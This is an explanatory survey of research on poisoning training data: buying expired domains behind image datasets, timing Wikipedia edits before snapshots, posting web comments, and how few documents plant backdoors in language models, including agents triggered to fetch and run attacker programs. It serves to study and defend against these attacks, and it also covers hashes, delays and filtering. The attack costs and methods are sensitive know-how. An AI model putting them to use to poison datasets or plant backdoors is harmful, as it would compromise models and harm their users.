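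The assumption that the accounts act independently fails in this case, even though the record of origin can be entirely accurate, since each account did send its ten labels. Baracaldo and colleagues leave colluding suppliers to future research. Such accounts may be free. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that an attacker can inject data into a system trained on user data just by registering as a user. Bursztein's advice to limit how much each account contributes to a spam filter has the same weakness.

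A developer can make the attack harder by grouping the data according to something more difficult to duplicate than a user name, such as a payment account or a physical device. The 15 accounts would then count as one supplier if their wages all went to the same bank account.

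## Web pages that outsiders can change before they are collected

A web page is usually identified only by its address. By the time a developer downloads the page, the address may have a new owner or the text may have changed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how cheaply an outsider could exploit this. Most earlier research assumed that the attacker could already change the training set, and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could make those changes, and found two ways that don't require access to the developer's systems or guessing which pages a crawler will visit.

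### Images at expired addresses

Many large image datasets list only the web address where the publisher found each image and a caption or label for it. Publishers leave out the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images listed in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion entries from the non-profit organisation LAION, would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the publisher did.

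The files at the listed addresses can change after the list is published. People rent domain names (the "example.org" part of an address), and when an owner stops paying, someone else can register the name and decide what the old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different files at the same address. The new owner cannot add entries to the list or change the captions.

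The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of a dataset's images that $1,000 would have bought if the buyer started with the domains that cost least per image.

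| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 million | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 million | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
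| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | 0.32% |

The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%. The three oldest datasets label faces with names, and the others pair images with captions. Older lists contain more dead addresses, so the same money buys a larger share of their images, but a larger share can be fewer images. In PubFig, 0.32% is about 190 images, while 0.05% of LAION-400M is about 200,000. Only $60 a year would have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images.

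A dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. COYO-700M came out during the study, on 30 August 2022, and on that day an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains had lapsed during that time.

An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison a dataset only if people still download images from that domain. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests for a year. They counted a download only if one computer requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. CC-3M had at least 29 a month. The three largest datasets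 had between two and seven a month each, because people mostly download smaller selections from them. The researchers' server answered every request with "not found", so nobody received a false image.

They also checked whether someone had already used this method by looking for domains with both a new owner and changed images. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a domain reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they no longer had the original files and had to use a looser comparison that a careful attacker might pass.

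### A test with false images

The researchers tested the effect of such poison only on their own computers. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to give an image and its caption similar internal representations, on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some of the images that an attacker could have controlled by buying $1,000 worth of domains. For one target, they replaced the images in 1,000 entries with "apple" in the caption with the same unrelated picture. The attacker in this test writes no captions, but can choose domains whose images already have the right word in their captions.

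The poisoned model gave six of the ten chosen pictures the attacker's label. In a second test, the researchers replaced images whose captions the dataset marked as unsafe. The image generator Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which uses a CLIP model to compare pictures with a list of unsafe concepts, then flagged nine of ten harmless pictures. Each of the 20 targets required 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for a total of about 0.005%.

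These results come from a single training run, and each attack affects only one picture the attacker chose beforehand. The poison consisted of 1,000 copies of the same file. A developer who deletes duplicate images before training would remove nearly all of them, so an attacker would have to vary the copies, which was not tested.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would probably be gone before anyone collected the page. Developers, however, use the complete snapshots that Wikipedia offers because it forbids crawling the live site. These snapshots have supplied over 75% of the words used to train the language model BERT and 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection.

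In 2022, snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month. The programs that made them took nearly a day to go through the articles, in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict roughly when a program would reach an article and edit the article shortly before. Volunteers might undo the edit an hour later, but the snapshot would keep it permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

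They estimated its chances without editing anything. Their predictions were right to within about 30 minutes for most articles. They could not observe the exact moment at which a program had copied each article, but edit histories narrowed it to an interval, from $t_i^{\text{low}}$ to $t_i^{\text{high}}$ for article $i$. If $e_i$ is the time of the malicious edit and $R(x)$ is the share of reverted edits that volunteers undo within a time $x$, the estimated success rate over all articles $D$ is

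$$A = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[e_i \le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]\,\Big(1 - R\big(t_i^{\text{high}} - e_i\big)\Big)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program copied an article at some point between 12:20 and 13:00. The calculation counts an edit made at 12:30 as a failure, although it may have been made before the program copied the article. An edit made at noon has to last until 13:00, and its chance of doing so is about 32%, the share of reversions in 18 months of records that took longer than an hour. The average result over all articles was 6.5%.

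The timing formula is conservative, but other parts of the estimate are rougher. The researchers identified reversions by words such as "revert" in the editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the previous edit. They also chose the best timing in hindsight. The 6.5% figure is the chance that one edit gets through, not the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could expect to poison, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. But an attacker could repeat an edit after someone removes it, and the figure leaves out poison that no volunteer notices, which would enter the next snapshot whatever the timing.

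Of the 35 other language editions that the researchers examined, 22 had a higher estimated attack success rate than the English one. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing is easier to predict. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

### File hashes

Cryptographic hashes can, in principle, completely prevent split-view poisoning. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the publisher lists a hash beside each address, a downloader can compute the hash of each file received and discard any that do not match.

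Hash checks also reject images that websites have changed harmlessly, for example by resizing or compressing them. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M files from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical. A developer who checked the hashes would have lost 1.8 million usable images along with any poisoned ones. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of the usable images, but attackers can craft a false image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

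Reviewers for a 2024 security conference accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those protections. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper also came without hashes, which supports their reply. The reviewers were right in theory, but many developers will leave out a protection that excludes more than half of the available images.

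Six of the ten datasets now publish hashes, including all four from LAION. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could check them. The researchers added a check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. According to its documentation, img2dataset computes a hash of each image by default but compares it with the published one only if the user turns this on.

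Because of this research, LAION (2024) computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023. It had assembled the original list by the summer of 2022, so these hashes cannot be used to detect files that were replaced between those dates. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. The revised list, Re-LAION-5B, includes a hash of each image file beside its address, according to Heise's short news report *RE-LAION-5B*.

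### Slower and less predictable snapshots

For Wikipedia, the attacker's advantage lies in knowing when a program will copy an article. If the program instead took the articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit that lasted two and a half hours, the average time before volunteers detected vandalism, would be in place at the right moment only about a tenth of the time:

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

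of articles would be safe from a single edit. An attacker with many accounts could weaken this protection by making the edit again each time someone removed it.

The other remedy is to copy the articles but delay releasing the snapshot, and to apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. About half of the edits that volunteers eventually revert are undone within five minutes, and about 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave about a fifth as much of this vandalism as a five-minute delay. Only trusted editors' corrections should count, because otherwise an attacker could delete good text during the delay. Neither remedy works well for articles that few people watch, or for poison that looks like a reasonable edit.

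Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and its researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since been rebuilding its snapshot system, but its stated aims are to protect others' right to copy and continue the project and to reduce maintenance. In January 2026, Wikimedia set out to end the mid-month snapshots and phase out the old files, and its download page now directs users to new monthly ones. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but a monthly schedule alone does not randomize the order or delay the release. The 6.5% estimate describes the old system and may no longer apply.

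Hashes and delays help little with general web crawls, because there is no trusted original to compare with and no editor reviews every page. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only material that appears on many separate websites. However, an attacker could get around this check by posting the same material on thousands of sites, and many sites let visitors post comments.

### Comments on other people's pages

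Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of pretraining text that draws mostly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the rest of the web. They asked how often a comment posted on somebody else's page would end up in a training set, after all the steps by which developers turn raw pages into text. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

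$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the step before. For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced existing comments in saved pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to extract the text. It kept 71.9% of them, and dropped the rest along with menus and other page furniture. Then they applied Dolma 3's filters, which 5.5% of the remaining pages passed:

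$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. The next table follows a million crawled pages through the same steps, with the filters shown separately.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | – | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
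| Text is in English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality score is high enough for the topic | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents, though these were far longer than a comment. To get 250 comments into the training set, an attacker would on average have to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

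pages. This sounds like a lot of posting, but the number includes the pages that have no comments at all. Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 would have any, so the attacker would post 6,300 comments, of which some 4,500 would survive extraction and 250 the filters.

Graf and colleagues simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites. They posted comments only on their own local copies of WordPress, the most common system for pages with comments, with settings that let anonymous visitors post. Their estimate does not account for the chance that a real site would hold a comment for approval, block automated posting or delete the comment before the next crawl.

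Another reason the first probability is probably too high is that it includes all pages where the researchers detected comments, whether or not a stranger could add one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If the same share held in the main sample, the overall figure would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to look through some 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. Opening accounts would let the attacker comment on more pages but would take more work.

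Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067%. However, an attacker could reach the full 0.13% only by posting a poisoned comment on every page that has comments. The two percentages also have different bases, since 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering and 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterwards.

### What filtering and rewriting remove

The filters rejected about 19 of every 20 poisoned pages that reached them, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison: 7.2% of the pages passed with their original comments, compared with 5.5% with the poison. Dolma 3's filters assess a page as a whole, and a short comment seldom changes the result for a long article. Removing duplicate pages made no difference. In another test, the language model GPT-4.1 repeatedly revised the comments using the results of earlier rounds, but this did not significantly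 increase the share that got past the filters.

These figures come from one set of filters, published for Dolma 3. Companies that keep their filters secret may remove more text or less. A developer collecting text in a less common language would replace the English filter, and might have so few pages that a modest number of comments would make up a noticeable share of the text.

An attacker could also try buying advertisements, since an advertiser can put text on thousands of pages without asking their owners. Graf and colleagues found over a million advertising slots in the crawl, but none contained a text advertisement, and 93% were empty placeholders. An advertising network normally fills a slot only when a browser opens the page and runs its code. Common Crawl saves the page without running the code, so it never receives the advertisement.

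Some crawlers run the code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. In 76% of the slots, the advertisement appeared inside a separate frame, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 6% contained ordinary text, but it was all either stray program code or search topics suggested by Google, and none of it came from an advertiser. The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. A paid article that a site publishes as its own would appear in the text like any other article.

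Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had passed every filter, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison in the page | Pages tested | Poison left after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
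| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger with a harmful request and answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

The third row counts pages that kept the trigger. The harmful answer survived in 70% of pages, but it can't teach a backdoor without the trigger. Paraphrasing removes nonsense strings because they add nothing to the meaning, but it keeps fluent claims, true or false, because they do. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker who wanted 250 surviving claims would have to try about 285,000 pages instead of 190,000, while one who relied on random characters would need more than 15 million. Rewriting is therefore a fairly strong defence against the backdoors in this test but a weak one against propaganda.

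Graf and colleagues tested separately, on small models, whether the surviving comments change what a model writes. For the collection stage, they suggest that developers extract comments separately from the main text and either drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as suspicious. All of these measures would also remove some honest discussion, which may be the most useful text on a technical forum page. Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post and remove repetitive comments. Because 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, a change to WordPress could protect many of them at once.

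## How much poisoned text a language model needs

An attacker who posts a few thousand comments might get 250 poisoned texts into a web corpus, but this only helps if 250 texts can change a model trained on many millions of others. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison. More recent experiments suggest that for a simple backdoor, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the corpus. The evidence on more complicated behaviours is mixed.

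### A fixed share of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in pretraining data survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and tried four attacks. One made the model output gibberish after a trigger. The others aimed to implant a false belief, make the model comply with harmful requests, or make it reveal its prompt.

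With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Souly and colleagues note that the fourth, which involved harmful requests, mostly did not survive. The gibberish attack survived even with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

A tenth of a percent of a large model's training data is a lot of text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. For a model with 600 million parameters, 0.1% would be about 7,100 documents.

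Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a fixed share of poisoned data was also a fixed number of poisoned documents. Comparing model sizes therefore could not show whether the share or the number mattered.

### 250 documents at four sizes

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while the clean data grew with the model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data. They ran each test three times, training 72 models in total.

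The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. The perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i)\Big)$$

where $p(w_i)$ is the probability of token $w_i$ given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was over 200 at every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

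The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000$$

tokens. The table gives this amount as a share of the training data at each size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

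The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

This is likely because clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, just as clean photographs hardly ever have a yellow square in the corner, so adding more clean documents does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset any remaining dilution.

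They tested the idea in another way with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. They took copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from about 25%, 50% and 99% of the way through and trained each on the same poison, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three copies learned the backdoor within four batches of poisoned examples, although the last had already seen about four times as much clean text as the first. (A batch is a group of examples that the training program uses for one update of the parameters.)

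In further runs, the poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen equal numbers of poisoned examples again had similar attack success rates. The main exception was that each poisoned example was less effective when the researchers packed many into one batch. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An outsider's poison would normally be scattered across the corpus, so batching would rarely be a problem for the attacker.

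The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour and one kind of document. A web comment like those in the previous section has perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the poisoned text that Souly and colleagues used. They varied the number of documents but did not test whether much shorter ones would work as well. Their result held in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards, so applying it to today's leading models is an extrapolation.

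### Fewer than 100 examples in fine-tuning

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning, where an attacker might be a contractor who writes example answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate at a given number of poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results:

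$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples and $k$ the number of poisoned ones. The formula gives a 50% success rate at about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000, so the number needed grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same data.

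They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. Raising it 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker who does not know the developer's settings therefore cannot know exactly how much poison to supply, even if dataset size hardly matters.

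### Clean training after the poison

Poison that works at the end of pretraining may not last until the model is released. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 updates, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate of weakening varied across three ways of mixing the poison into the earlier data, in no pattern the researchers felt able to explain. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

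Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. To counter the switch to German, the researchers wrote examples in which the model answered a German question in English. Training on at least 100 of these reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure brought it close to zero on Pythia.

The researchers meant this to imitate safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The comparison is reasonable for backdoors that unlock harmful answers, because developers already train against those answers, but it is less reassuring for a behaviour that no developer has thought to train against.

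Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic safety training, and they describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues survived safety training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted through safety training more often in larger models, but they had planted those backdoors during fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

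### Agents that run commands

A model that can operate a computer could do more damage than one that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by writing commands for a computer to execute. The attacker adds text to the pretraining corpus but can't influence anything afterwards. The attacker wants the finished agent to respond to a trigger by downloading and running a program that the attacker controls.

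The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then gave every model three stages of clean training, first on example answers, many of them involving commands, then on safety preferences, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks with automatically checked results.

The experiments tested both rare and ordinary strings as triggers. A rare string almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. If the trigger is an ordinary string, it can occur in the victim's own requests, and the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the model is trained.

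The agent produced 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test requests. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded and the share of individual answers that contained the command, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
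|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting 32 tries makes sense if the attacker gets many chances and needs only one success, but it gives much higher numbers than a single try. It also shows how unevenly the attack works. If every try on every request had a 1.8% chance of success, the score for 32 tries would be

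$$1 - (1-0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The actual score was 10.5%, so the rare trigger must have worked fairly often on a few requests and almost never on the rest.

The clean training did little to remove the backdoor from the largest model. With the ordinary trigger, the score over 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the rare trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Unlike the training on German questions with English answers, this training was not aimed at the backdoor's behavior, here a malicious command.

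Immediately after pretraining, the score with the ordinary trigger averaged only 30.2% because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested for the backdoor at that point could have underestimated it.

Other results confirm that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never wrote the command, and without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries after the clean training. On general tests after pretraining, the poisoned and clean models had average scores within a percentage point of each other.

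The success rates depend heavily on how the attacker writes the poison. The figures above come from the more effective of two approaches. With the other, the success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. The test counted commands the agent wrote, not programs it ran. A second language model judged that nearly all of the commands would have worked, but many real agents ask for permission before running something from the internet.

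### When 250 documents are not enough

In the corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also trained a few models with less poisoned text. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, based on one training run for each amount.

| Poisoned documents | Poison rate (tokens) | Success in 32 tries | Success in a single try |
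|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 documents, the backdoor was still detectable but worked on only about 14 of 1,000 requests. This result is slightly better than the one with 50,000 documents, but the difference is probably noise. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five models tested, which covered all three sizes and both triggers.

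This doesn't directly contradict Souly and colleagues, because the documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, the 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match, and its single-try success rate was 0.07%. So an amount of text that reliably teaches a model to produce gibberish doesn't reliably teach an agent a specific command that survives three more stages of training.

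One of the extra runs fits neither the idea that an attack needs a fixed share of poisoned text nor the idea that it needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, scored 20.8% with the rare trigger over 32 tries. Models of the same size in the main experiment averaged only 4.0%, although they were trained on ten times as many poisoned documents at four times the poison rate. Chance could explain some of this difference, since scores in the main experiment varied a lot. With the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

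### Larger models and fading preferences

In the main experiment, the average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found a similar result over a wider range of model sizes, where a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors from mild poisoning much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. If this trend continues at larger sizes, the largest commercial models would be the easiest to poison.

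Graf and colleagues' results at first seem to show the opposite. They estimated how many web comments reach a training set, then tested how such comments affect a model. Their poisoned text favoured one company over a rival, for example Citroën over Renault, and had no trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations.

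To measure the preference, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's company about 50% of the time. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each poisoned model favoured that company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
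|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the higher poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining differences of one to three points are too small to interpret with much confidence, because the test had only 20 items for each of three pairs of companies. When Graf and colleagues wrote the poison as plain text without conversation labels, fine-tuning removed the effect from the largest model.

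The results before fine-tuning support the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The larger model had trained on 11 times as much clean text, but a similar amount of poison had a similar effect. These results are a partly independent check, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the studies by Zhang, Souly and Hu but not this one.

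The experiments differ in several ways that affect what they can show about size.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, main experiment | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Malicious command after a trigger | Preference for a company, no trigger |
| Parameters | 600 million to 13 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Clean data in larger models | More | The same | More |
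| Poison in larger models | The same | The same | More, at a fixed share |
| Measure | Perplexity of the output | Command in at least one of 32 answers | More probable of two sentences |
| Result in larger models | About the same | Stronger after clean training | Weaker after fine-tuning |

The trigger may be the most important difference. It separates the poisoned behaviour from ordinary conversation, so clean training can change how the model normally answers without affecting the backdoor much. A preference between two car makers has no trigger and affects answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning changes in general. If larger models learn more from the same fine-tuning data, they could lose more of an implanted preference and still keep a backdoor.

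The two studies also measure different things. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent writes a malicious command once in 32 tries, even if the command is improbable on each try. Graf and colleagues measure a shift in probability, which may not change what the model writes. Nobody has yet tested both behaviours in the same models with the same later training, which would be the most direct way to find out how size affects each.

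### False medical claims

The kind of attack that makes a model prefer one car maker could also spread dangerous medical advice. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by inserting false medical information into the Pile, a public text collection. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

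Some medical topics are probably easier to poison than others. Alber and colleagues counted mentions of medical concepts in the Pile and found that common terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest. The same number of false articles would therefore make up a much larger share of the text about an obscure drug than of the text about high blood pressure. For a false claim without a trigger, this share could matter more than the false articles' share of the whole corpus, because true statements about the drug counteract the false ones during training.

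The researchers also offer a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It can catch a false claim whether it came from an attacker, a mistake on the web or the model inventing facts. But it works only for claims that fit such a database, so it would not help against a malicious command or a preference for one company.

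### Damage to the whole model

For an availability attack, which makes a model worse in general, the share of poisoned data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on corpora with different shares of randomly corrupted text. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an otherwise identical clean model:

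$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of tokens that are poisoned, $P$ is the perplexity, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as that share falls.

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Simple theory instead predicts an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near the minimum of a smooth loss, the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poison should therefore reduce the damage to a quarter.

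To explain this, they analysed a simplified model in which rare clean examples carry a lot of information. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples with a cut-off $\tau$. A low cut-off throws away information from rare clean examples, while a high one gives poisoned examples more influence. When each feature appears in only a few training examples, the total error is roughly

$$K\tau^{-q} + C'\varepsilon\,\tau^{2}$$

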